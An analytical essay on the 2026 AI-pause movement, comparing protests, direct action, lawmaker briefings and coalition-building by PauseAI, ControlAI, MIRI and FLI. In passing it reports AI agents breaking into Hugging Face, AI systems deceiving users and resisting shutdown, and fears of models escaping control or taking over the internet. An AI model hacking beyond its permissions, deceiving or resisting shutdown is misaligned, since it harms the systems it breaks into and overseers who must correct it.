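WIRED counted "20 or so" PauseAI protesters in London in May 2024, according to Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?* Before mid-2025, PauseAI UK's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and a new group, Pull the Plug, organised a march of about 300 people past the London offices of several AI companies. On 21 November 2026, PauseAI led a march from the BBC to Downing Street. Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, reported "hundreds" of marchers, while CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reported nearly a thousand.

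The size of the February march is also uncertain. PauseAI (2026) announced "more than 300". Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* gives an estimate of 300 at the peak, and one of 500 from Pull the Plug for the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. A volunteer who describes the march in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembers "thousands". Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, says that nobody could see the whole crowd at once. Sign-ups are even less reliable. PauseAI's event page for a protest at Google DeepMind lists 129 people as having gone, but Transformer puts attendance at PauseAI's protest that summer at a few dozen.

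It is also unclear how many of the February marchers wanted a pause. Da Rui and Fournes say that people who had come because of AI's present harms arrived at the same demand on their own during the discussion. Transformer found a wider range of views, including those of a musician who wanted to license legitimate uses of AI.

London's march was the largest AI safety protest at the time, but a larger one soon followed. Michaël Trazzi, a film-maker and former AI researcher, runs Stop the AI Race, a separate group in San Francisco that asks the head of every major AI company to promise to pause if all the others credibly do the same. Nearly 200 people marched with the group in March 2026 and about 400 in July, according to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026). In September, after a summer of alarming news, only dozens came, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic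 in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). The September march was on a Thursday and the July one on a Saturday, which may explain part of the drop.

PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups rose sharply that same month. In mid-2026 about 200 people a month were applying, or just under 50 a week. The Guardian (2026) reported that this doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Sign-ups then reached 681 in the week when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, but the news probably caused most of the increase. This fits PauseAI UK's view that progress in AI will drive its growth more than anything it does.

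Signing up takes far less effort than marching, and marching takes less than working regularly. In the spring of 2026, PauseAI UK had about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 it could rely on to turn up. The 681 will matter if a fair number are still active in a year.

### Doubling every seven months

PauseAI UK has described a future in which its protests double in size every seven months until an AI disaster short of extinction brings a million people to Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations for a pause. At that rate alone, growing from 300 people to a million would take almost seven years. A reader who wanted PauseAI UK to keep its funding pointed out that the trend would produce only about 10,000 marchers by early 2029. The disaster would have to increase turnout a hundredfold to reach a million.

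The reader put the chance of the scenario at roughly 0.5%, assuming a 50% chance that the doubling continues, a 10% chance of a suitable disaster and a 10% chance that the government responds. Miller objected that the last two are closely linked, since a government is fairly likely to respond once a disaster has happened, and he put the chance of the disaster itself at 30%. If "fairly likely" means 50%, and the chance of continued doubling stays the same, the result is 7.5%. The two estimates differ by a factor of fifteen, almost entirely because of guesses about an event that has no precedent.

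The trend rests on a handful of protests. Miller told the press in February 2026 that every protest was bigger than the last, but in his exchange with the reader he acknowledged that one in February 2025 had been smaller. He had been busy and had put less work into it, and he said that turnout always depends strongly on the work that goes into organising. That is a good reason to fund organisers, but not to expect protests to grow automatically as AI improves. The reader also suggested counting only half of the 2026 marchers, or 150, because Pull the Plug had brought many of them. Miller thought that was too low, since more people had signed up through PauseAI, but he agreed that nobody should take the seven-month figure seriously.

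The November march doesn't settle the matter, because the trend predicts about 730 people by then, which fits both "hundreds" and "nearly a thousand".

PauseAI UK's other scenario is more modest and needs no disaster. The group would have 10,000 dedicated volunteers, about fifteen for each MP, who would write and request meetings whenever Parliament dealt with AI. The model is the American sugar lobby, which is small but very persistent. Miller gives this scenario a 20% chance before AI transforms society if PauseAI UK keeps its present staff and funding, and about 50% if it has ten staff. The plan would still need a hundred times as many people as the group can now rely on. But it fits the argument about the idle MEP better than a giant march does, because she would know that the people writing to her were her own voters.

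### Blockades, hunger strikes and disrupted dinners

Stop AI wants a permanent international ban on both AGI and superintelligence, and breaks the law to draw attention to this demand. Morgan (2026), who interviewed its co-founder Guido Reichstadter for the magazine UnHerd, describes members blocking office entrances and chaining doors shut. The group hoped to use the trial that followed to put the extinction threat from AI before a jury of ordinary people, which it said would be a first. In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage during a talk by Sam Altman and served him with a subpoena to appear, for which Stop AI claimed credit.

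Reichstadter had left Stop AI by September 2025, when he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. Trazzi and another protester, Denys Sheremet, began one outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked DeepMind to halt development if other companies did too. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025), Trazzi fainted and ended his strike on the advice of two doctors. Reichstadter lasted 30 days on water, vitamins and electrolytes. Several publications covered the strikes, but Morgan reports that neither company responded.

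Stop AI has been nearly as hostile to people who share its fears. In 2025, according to Transformer, one of its protesters jumped on stage at a conference of effective altruists and called a speaker a murderer. Another protester interrupted an event with Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the March 2023 letter.

Pull the Plug takes its methods from climate protest. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, founded it with Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. It wants citizens' assemblies with legally binding powers to decide how AI develops. The Guardian reported in October 2026 that it had about 300 members, mostly aged 20 to 40, and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry. Four members had just disrupted a dinner where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was speaking. They unfurled a banner and shouted until staff wrestled them out, then posted a video.

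A month earlier, a member of Pull the Plug had stood on a chair at an AI event in London and made a speech that received 153,000 likes on Instagram. She spoke about a 10% chance that AI would destroy everyone within a decade and about data centres causing drought, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Londra'daki yapay zeka etkinliğinde "yapay zeka insanlardan çalıyor" eylemi*. PauseAI would not treat those two fears as equally serious. The speech reached far more people than any of PauseAI's marches, but Pull the Plug had only about 300 members a few weeks later.

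Supporters of direct action argue that it shifts what the public regards as reasonable. *Alistair's Shortform*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a moratorium on AI should be easier to win than a ban on new fossil fuel licences, because society would give up less and AI companies are fewer and perhaps less powerful than oil companies. That difference in power has surely shrunk as AI companies have grown. *Go Mobilize*, which compares AI protests with earlier protests against genetically modified crops, offers better support. Both kinds of protest got a lot of press coverage for their size, and sudden events helped turn European opinion against the crops. But this is an argument for small protests in general, including legal ones.

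Fournes told the Guardian that direct action was "extremely counterproductive". He expects it to provoke an "immune response" from society and help AI companies portray the whole movement as criminal. This is hard to reconcile with Moyer's scheme, in which a movement stalls without its Rebels. Da Rui and Fournes write that the ecosystem needs radical activists, though they refuse to ally with anyone they expect to encourage violence or undermine their long-term aims. PauseAI UK marched with Pull the Plug in February 2026, and by October Pull the Plug was openly advocating tactics that Fournes condemns. PauseAI might benefit from Rebels as long as the public doesn't confuse them with PauseAI, but a joint march makes that confusion more likely.

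Protesters face growing legal risks. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters. The Guardian describes her as the first anti-AI protester believed to have been jailed for direct action.

### Does talk of extinction encourage violence?

In the autumn of 2025, members of Stop AI were arguing about how frightening its message should be. Its banners had read "AI Will Kill Us All". Matthew Hall, a newly elected leader, thought that people who get too scared shut down, and he moved the group away from talking only about extinction. Morgan reports that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder, stormed out of a planning meeting that November, apparently because he thought the group was abandoning its radical message.

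Kirchner then allegedly assaulted Hall and renounced nonviolence. Stop AI said a member had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. Callers told police he was threatening to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", which led to the lockdown there. Goldman reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that Kirchner was still missing the following April.

On 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. He had been a member of PauseAI's public Discord forum for two years. He posted 34 messages there, including one in December 2025 that read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He had also joined Stop AI's forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI says it told him yes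 and that he posted nothing more.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence. But she argues that when prominent figures such as Eliezer Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent, young and anxious followers can become radical without anyone telling them to attack. She told Goldman that the November lockdown had been a warning sign.

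The claim is plausible, since a person who believes that a company is about to kill everyone has an obvious motive to stop it by force, and both men had spent time in groups that discuss extinction constantly. But two cases are too few to tell whether the rhetoric made them violent or whether they were already close to violence and sought out the most alarming message. Other attacks had different motives, so anger about AI can evidently turn violent even when arguments about superintelligence play little part. In the same month as the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis politician over plans for data centres. In September 2026, vandals smashed windows at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, and they or others left graffiti about burning data centres, either at Mila or at a nearby software company.

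Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, sharply distinguishes people who want to destroy technology by force from groups that want regulation or a pause. He told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. He sees a greater danger in ignoring their concerns, and gives the example of the Luddites, who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machinery. In October he told the Guardian that anti-AI violence was quite likely to become more prominent, and that more people could be drawn to it if governments did not meet demands for accountability and democratic control.

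Stop AI's leaders make a similar case. Valerie Sizemore, one of its five current leaders, said that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". This may be true of some members, but the Altman suspect is a poor example, because Stop AI silenced him with a warning and did not involve him in any of its work. Banning talk of violence protects a group's reputation, but the group may then lose track of the person most likely to act violently.

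PauseAI condemned the attack and said that none of the suspect's messages contained an explicit call to violence. Elmore stressed that the Discord server was separate from PauseAI US and that the suspect had never had an official role there. She said PauseAI vets its volunteers and tightly controls its message. Da Rui and Fournes list an association with violence among the main ways their movement could fail. They consider it reversible if PauseAI publicly cuts all ties fast enough, and catastrophic if it does not. Rapid growth makes this risk harder to manage. In the week of Coxon's warning, PauseAI received more applications than it had previously received in three months, and vetting volunteers does not screen people who only join the chat.

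## The case for asking lawmakers to ban superintelligence

ControlAI wants an international prohibition on superintelligence. Its leaders think that most politicians ignore superintelligence because nobody has explained the danger to them, and that one frank conversation is often enough to win their support. ControlAI starts with an expert briefing, while PauseAI wants voters to write to politicians for months before an expert briefs them. ControlAI has turned these conversations into a routine that junior staff can learn.

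### How the plan works

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* has two steps. The first is to write policies that would stop superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. The second is to explain the danger to everyone involved in democratic decisions, including legislators, civil servants and journalists, and persuade each of them to take a position on those policies. ControlAI wants governments to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, along with dangerous capabilities such as hacking and automated AI research. It also wants them to license advanced AI and require companies to show, before running a system, that it won't use forbidden capabilities.

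ControlAI began with legislators. In late 2024 it started writing to members of the British parliament and the devolved legislatures, none of whom it knew. Two of its staff usually attend each briefing. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour write in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that they want the lawmaker to understand what superintelligence is, why it could cause extinction, and how countries could enforce an agreement not to build it. García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that lawmakers are often surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to. One parliamentarian interrupted her to complain that they could "go home very aware and still not know what to do". She now brings up practical next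 steps earlier in the meeting.

At the end, the staff ask the lawmaker to sign ControlAI's short *Campaign Statement*. Signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They praise specialised AI for its uses in science and medicine, warn that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and ask Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

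This is a much milder request than a ban. An MP from the governing party could sign it just to hold her government to its word. She wouldn't have to claim that AI could cause extinction, because the statement attributes that view to other people. García Martínez describes the signature as a first stage, after which the conversations moved towards a prohibition. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany asks for a prohibition from the start. Its English text calls for protecting Germans but then says "Canada should negotiate" the agreement, so ControlAI evidently reuses its material from country to country.

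ControlAI then encourages signatories to speak publicly. It counts a speech, article or interview only if its staff had already briefed the lawmaker and the lawmaker explicitly mentions extinction risk from AI or preventing superintelligence. When it had about 110 British supporters, it had counted 21 of these statements.

Ordinary supporters also have a part in the plan. ControlAI's website has a tool for emailing a representative, and its *How to Help* gives fuller instructions. Supporters adapt a template, explain the danger, propose the policies in an attached brief and demand that the government make them law. Americans can also approach officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. ControlAI offers a call with its staff to supporters who have contacted more than five officials. People can also follow the plan without joining an organisation. Torres's *Congressional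 Briefing Printouts* provides a four-page handout for meetings in Washington and a one-page cheat sheet for the speaker.

### Who has been briefed and who has signed

In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza reports that 125 British lawmakers had signed the statement by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026) still gave the total as "more than 125" in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*.

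| Country | Lawmakers briefed | Lawmakers who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | More than 150 | 125 by May 2026 |
| United States | 18 members of Congress in person, and staff at more than 90 offices | No figure given |
| Canada | About 100 | No figure given |

ControlAI says it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in total, counting those in Germany. In Canada, one employee with no previous policy experience did all the briefings, and ControlAI says this work led to several parliamentary hearings.

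Only about half of the British lawmakers ControlAI briefed went on to sign, not counting those who already supported the campaign before the meeting, although the figures seem to show that five in six did. Half of the 150 or 160 briefed is no more than 80, so at least 40 of the signatories seem to have joined without being persuaded by a briefing. Some signed by email, or in person before the meeting began. By lgonza's estimate, emails from constituents account for only five to ten signatures.

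Many of the others probably signed because colleagues had. García Martínez recalls that the first ten signatures were the hardest to get. The number grew steadily to 40 or 50, and then supporters began introducing ControlAI to other lawmakers and meetings became easier to arrange. This fits Fournes's comparison of politicians to fund managers, since each new name makes signing less risky for the next lawmaker.

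Even the rate of one in two is probably higher than ControlAI could expect from an average lawmaker. It has met only about one in nine of Britain's legislators, and those who accept a meeting about superintelligence are presumably more open to the subject than those who ignore the request.

Lgonza compared ControlAI's campaign with eight others in Britain and judged it among the fastest. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, took five and a half years to gain the support of 246 parliamentarians, while ControlAI gained half as many in sixteen months with about three staff on the task. Members of a community that works with ControlAI made the comparison, and they disclose this connection. The comparison also favours ControlAI by treating the two requests as equally demanding, even though Zero Hour's supporters back a particular bill.

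A letter in September 2026 was a better test of support for a ban. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill prohibiting superintelligence, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The letter had about three-quarters as many signatories as the milder statement had at Westminster by May, so most of ControlAI's support may well extend to a ban. Four of the five signatories Stan names had also signed the statement. The timing helped, because Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic came just days earlier.

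In the United States, ControlAI has relied more on messages from voters. It says it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials. British supporters had sent just over 10,000 emails by May, so most of these messages must have come from Americans. But 18 members is only about 3% of Congress, and many of the other meetings were with staff.

### Saying "extinction" to a politician

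Miotti and colleagues say that ControlAI had met lawmakers more than 300 times, and that most of the lawmakers had never had anyone explain extinction risk to them. Most hadn't heard of the 2023 CAIS statement. ControlAI blames experts, because it thinks many of them worry about extinction in private but use softer words in public. It says politicians are unimpressed to learn that an expert once signed a statement about extinction, because they would expect someone who believed it to talk about it constantly.

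When ControlAI first showed its British statement to MPs and their staff, they said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez almost believed them, but she kept the word and 125 lawmakers signed. The advice was wrong, but this doesn't prove that candour works better than softer language, because ControlAI never offered lawmakers a softer statement. A version about national security alone might have gained more signatures, or the same number.

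Candour also helps because lawmakers talk to each other. García Martínez gives every party the same account, since a politician who catches her changing it will stop trusting her. She found that a lawmaker's background, such as a degree in computer science or a child working in technology, affected meetings more than party did, though she had expected meetings with Conservatives and Labour to feel very different.

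ControlAI also refuses to campaign on other harms from AI, whereas PauseAI uses concern about job losses to draw people to its cause. ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes in its first year, but since the end of 2024 it has worked only on extinction risk. Miotti and colleagues consider it a failure if their staff spend time on job losses or autonomous weapons. They think that stopping superintelligence would require a government to give up economic and military advantages, and that politicians who merely dislike AI would settle for half-measures. They cite environmentalists who opposed nuclear power even though it would have helped against climate change. For the same reason, ControlAI does not support moratoriums on data centres.

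This discipline keeps the staff on message, but ControlAI can't impose it on the lawmakers. Luciana Berger, the peer who leads the campaign, described goals other than a ban to Ahmed. She said success for her would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, and she also wanted the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a security threat, "with guardrails put in place".

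### What would make a convinced lawmaker act

ControlAI's British results don't resolve PauseAI's objection that a convinced lawmaker may still have no electoral reason to act. About half of ControlAI's Westminster supporters are peers, who never face an election and so risk little by signing. The rest are roughly 46 MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons.

Miotti and colleagues reply that, unlike most political issues, extinction has almost nobody in favour of it, so their campaign mainly has to inform people rather than outspend an opponent, as a campaign on abortion must. They also plan to put pressure on lawmakers by asking supporters to contact their representatives. With $50 million a year, they would spend about $16 million on advertising and expect to have 2 million supporters within a year.

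The pressure on each lawmaker might still be light. About 2% of ControlAI's subscribers currently respond to each such request. At that rate, 2 million supporters would send about 40,000 messages, or roughly 90 per member of the House of Representatives. ControlAI's present American list would produce about seven per member. Miotti and colleagues assume only that the response rate would not fall tenfold as the list grows, but if it fell almost that far, each member would receive about ten messages. Miotti and colleagues would therefore concentrate on a few states, perhaps the swing states, where presidential campaigns might also notice.

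A commenter on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* put the objection in terms of "mistake vs conflict theory". In mistake theory, bad policy is an error that better information can correct, while in conflict theory it is a victory for one set of interests over another. If AI policy is a conflict, briefings will achieve little, because the winning side already knows what it wants. Replying to another comment there, ControlAI agreed that only a strong public movement pushing for regulation can solve the problem, so it is closer to PauseAI than its reliance on briefings suggests. The remaining disagreement is about how to build that movement. ControlAI mostly advertises and builds an email list, although it has begun to open local chapters, while PauseAI trains organisers.

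Some evidence supports the conflict view. Lgonza found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Ministers would have to negotiate a ban, and many of the people they hear from have a commercial reason to oppose it. ControlAI has briefed the prime minister's office but has spent most of its time on backbenchers.

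Miotti and colleagues at ControlAI estimate that $50 million a year would give them about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban, and $500 million about 30%. They call these figures mostly gut feeling. One hurdle they considered is that superintelligence must become one of the ten most prominent issues in the United States and in two or three other major countries. Here they largely concede PauseAI's point, since an issue that prominent would give lawmakers an electoral reason to act.

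### How MIRI came to the same demand

MIRI came to a similar position from technical research. In a written statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, compared the effect superintelligence could have on people to the effect people have had on other species. People have driven many species to extinction without hostility, because human goals conflicted with what those species needed. He argued that to avoid the same fate, people would need to know how to make AI systems pursue what people want, which would require at least a deep understanding of how those systems work.

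In January 2024 MIRI explained why it was turning to policy and public communication. It argued that research on controlling AI was very unlikely to succeed before companies built superintelligence, because they were making their systems more capable much faster than anyone was learning to control them. MIRI continued some research, but it now hoped governments would agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

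*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* made the argument to general readers in 2025. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose exactly what goals a system ends up with. They argue that a superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would take over the resources people need to live, even if it had no hatred of them. They mean the title literally, and expect everyone to die whichever company or country builds superintelligence first.

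Miotti and colleagues admire the book but wouldn't build an organisation around such work, because "you can't publish a book every week", whereas ControlAI can always hire someone to hold more briefings. That is true, but the two kinds of work also depend on each other. A lawmaker who hears an alarming claim from a stranger will want to know who else believes it, and it helps if the stranger can point to a widely discussed book.

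MIRI's researchers have also drafted the full text of an international agreement. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train AI, prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, and check compliance by tracking AI chips. The halt would last until superintelligence could be developed safely. The researchers acknowledge that countries would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would bear costs. They also accept that the agreement could open some paths to authoritarian rule, but they think the present course opens more.

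### Should governments ban superintelligence or slow AI down?

In 2026 people inside the AI companies began to call for slower progress. In June Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In July employees issued an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In September, days after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up, Common Dreams reported. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon endorsed the essay or its direction.

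ControlAI's Miotti argued in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". On this view, delaying superintelligence from 2029 to 2032 would matter little if it still killed everyone.

This overstates the case, because a delay could save everyone if researchers used it to learn how to control such a system. It would also give campaigners more time to win a ban. The dispute is partly about how likely the research is to succeed, and some Anthropic staff are doubtful. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, wrote that week that the field had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. If he is right, a slower race might still end in disaster unless the companies were also willing to stop.

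Amodei wants to limit how fast the most advanced models improve. His essay proposes outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Companies could keep building more capable systems, and the proposal does not rule out eventual superintelligence. Miotti instead wants to ban one kind of system, which he defines as swarms of fully autonomous AI powerful enough to outcompete humanity and beyond any human's control. AI for defence, science and business would remain lawful.

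Neither limit is easy to enforce. To control the pace, a regulator would have to measure capability and decide how fast is too fast. A ban on superintelligence faces a worse problem, because by Miotti's definition nobody could control the system once it existed, so proof of a violation would come too late. This is presumably why ControlAI also wants to prohibit hacking and automated AI research, which it regards as precursors.

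But precursors already exist, and the break-in at Hugging Face showed that a strict ban on AI that can hack would affect models that companies have already built. Miotti presents his ban as an alternative to "pacing" all AI, but he and his colleagues accept in their funding appeal that it would mean at least "significantly slowing down improvements in general-purpose AI". The main difference from Amodei's proposal is that Miotti would have governments set a limit that nobody may cross, while Amodei would rely partly on companies to agree on how fast to develop AI.

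A US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would both ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new department had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Sanders said drivers racing towards a cliff "don't just ease up on the gas pedal", as quoted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

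Anthropic has proposed a far narrower law. Its draft bill, described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, would let the government block the release or use of a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Such a law could stop a particular dangerous model, but slowing the industry would still depend on agreements between companies that make money by moving fast.

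Either approach would need other countries to cooperate. Amodei calls for global cooperation because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Miotti goes further. He wants the United States and its allies to ban superintelligence at home, seek bilateral agreements with other countries, and use their control over advanced chips to check that nobody cheats. He would rely on "credible deterrence" against countries that refuse, and he doesn't want a global regulator.

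Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed ControlAI's statement, thinks governments could agree on a ban. Browne (2026) argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control and that could destroy them all. The argument works if governments believe that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. A government that expected to control it would have a strong reason to build it first, because the military advantage would be enormous. Miotti's plan allows for this by including deterrence, which would hardly be necessary if every country already saw a ban as in its own interest.

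## The case for broad coalitions and step-by-step regulation

FLI, like ControlAI, wants a prohibition on superintelligence, but it tries to win one with allies who mostly care about other issues. During 2026 it brought together teachers, actors, evangelicals, bereaved parents and political commentators who object to AI companies for different reasons, and persuaded them to endorse a common list of demands. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, explained the reasoning in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026). She said her union can put only limited pressure on lawmakers over child safety by itself, but lawmakers get nervous if other unions, religious organisations and some of her political opponents join in.

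PauseAI also wants lawmakers to feel pressure from voters, but it has to recruit those voters a few at a time. Weingarten's union already has well over a million members and long experience of lobbying. FLI can use that influence without having to build its own, but only by campaigning on issues that teachers care about.

Supporters of this approach also favour laws that can pass soon. A government that bans superintelligence confronts the whole industry at once, whereas a state legislature can require companies to test chatbots or report accidents without deciding whether AI might kill everyone. Supporters hope each law will make the next one easier to pass, as officials learn how to supervise AI companies and legislators find they can vote for rules without losing their seats. FLI expects its advertising in five states to be a "springboard" for further safety measures, according to Hardin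 (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*.

### What each group is asking for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) states in *Our mission* that it aims to steer technology "towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks". Besides the prohibition, it asks for a global agreement on advanced AI and for state and federal safety rules. It also presses companies in ways that need no new law. Seven experts assess the safety practices of nine companies for its AI Safety Index. In 2026 it launched a hub for AI litigation and filed a brief in the New York Times's case against OpenAI, according to its newsletter.

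The Center for AI Safety says its purpose is to reduce "societal-scale risks" through research and advocacy. Its sister organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, works on legislation and promises to maximise the benefits of AI while minimising "global-scale risks". The fund wants measures that both parties can vote for. Its director, Varun Krovi, has useful experience for this as a former congressional chief of staff who worked on a federal risk management framework and the CHIPS and Science Act.

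In October 2026, CAIS backed a public statement that calls for a global slowdown of AI development through international agreements, whereas its 2023 statement on extinction made no specific demand. The new demand is closer to Amodei's position than to ControlAI's, since a slowdown need not end in a ban.

A group can get a law passed by lowering its demands, as Encode did in California. In 2024 Encode and the CAIS Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut those models down. The governor vetoed it. A year later Encode sponsored the narrower SB 53, which became law. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require a shutdown mechanism.

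Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, has fought attempts in Congress to stop states from passing their own AI laws. Step-by-step regulation depends on defeating those attempts, because most of the small steps so far have been state laws.

### How FLI built its coalition

The coalition took shape at a New Orleans hotel meeting that the Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026) dates to 26–28 January 2026. About 90 people came, and Nguyen reports that none knew who else would be there until they walked in. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, progressives who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president, and allies of Donald Trump. Several participants said Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, had invited them.

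FLI deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all endorsed the 23 principles for AI research that FLI drew up in 2017. But Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures programme, had noticed since then that companies came to dominate any discussion they joined. Without them, the participants agreed quickly, and at least 94% of those present approved each of the new principles. Since FLI chose the guests and left out the obvious opponents, that figure mainly shows that left and right can agree when the companies aren't there.

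FLI published the result, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, on 4 March 2026. According to *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), the coalition wrote the declaration over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, but FLI wrote the preamble. By late November, 908 named individuals and 313 organisations had signed the declaration (*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026). They include at least one industry figure, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later led AI at Microsoft.

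The coalition has less political weight than its number of organisations suggests. The endorsers listed in the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) range from national unions to a sports photography website, and several appear twice. The institute also had to correct its statement to reporters that the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, had signed. The signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. Even so, the endorsers include organisations with real political weight, such as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the consumer group Public Citizen, and few earlier campaigns on AI risk had such support.

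### Where extinction appears in FLI's appeals

FLI made three large public appeals between October 2025 and March 2026.

| | Superintelligence statement | "Protect What's Human" advertisements | Pro-Human AI Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2025 | February 2026 | March 2026 |
| Demand | A conditional prohibition on superintelligence | "Regulate AI" | 33 principles, one of them a conditional prohibition |
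| Main concerns | Jobs, freedom, loss of control | Work and childhood | Replacement of humans, concentrated power, children |
| Extinction | Last in a list of concerns in the introduction | Absent from the published excerpts | Absent |
| Supporters | Mostly scientists and public figures | Parents such as Megan Garcia | Organisations as well as individuals |

The October statement, Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, makes the most definite demand of the three. It calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Its introduction lists reasons for concern, starting with people becoming economically obsolete and ending with "potential human extinction". The Daily Beast put the last of these in its headline, *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*.

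A conditional ban can appeal to people who want different things. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who describes the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry thinks there is no need to build superintelligence at all. Both could sign the statement because it leaves open whether the conditions can ever be met. Joseph Gordon-Levitt, also an actor, seems to have had a different technology in mind. He objects to AI that imitates people, grooms children and makes money from advertising, and says this is what companies mean by "superintelligence". A law against superintelligence as FLI defines it would not cover most of that.

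Retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the Pope's AI adviser Paolo Benanti also signed. The total number of signatures is uncertain. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put it at 50,000, while FLI's web pages give 71,390 and 134,015, probably because FLI last updated them at different times. The 71,390 figure includes 5,000 names from a petition by another group, Ekō.

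The February advertisements are much vaguer about what FLI wants. One begins with "our hands built America", argues that a machine can't take pride in a hard day's work, and closes with "Protect what's human, regulate AI". Combs quotes another at length in *'Protect what's human'*. Its narrator wonders whether children will still grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, supported the campaign. FLI planned to spend up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, more than it spent on all marketing and communications in 2025.

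The vague slogan probably also keeps the campaign from counting as lobbying. The campaign's $8 million budget is 32 times the $250,000 that FLI could spend on grassroots lobbying in a year without owing tax, assuming FLI has chosen the dollar limit on lobbying.

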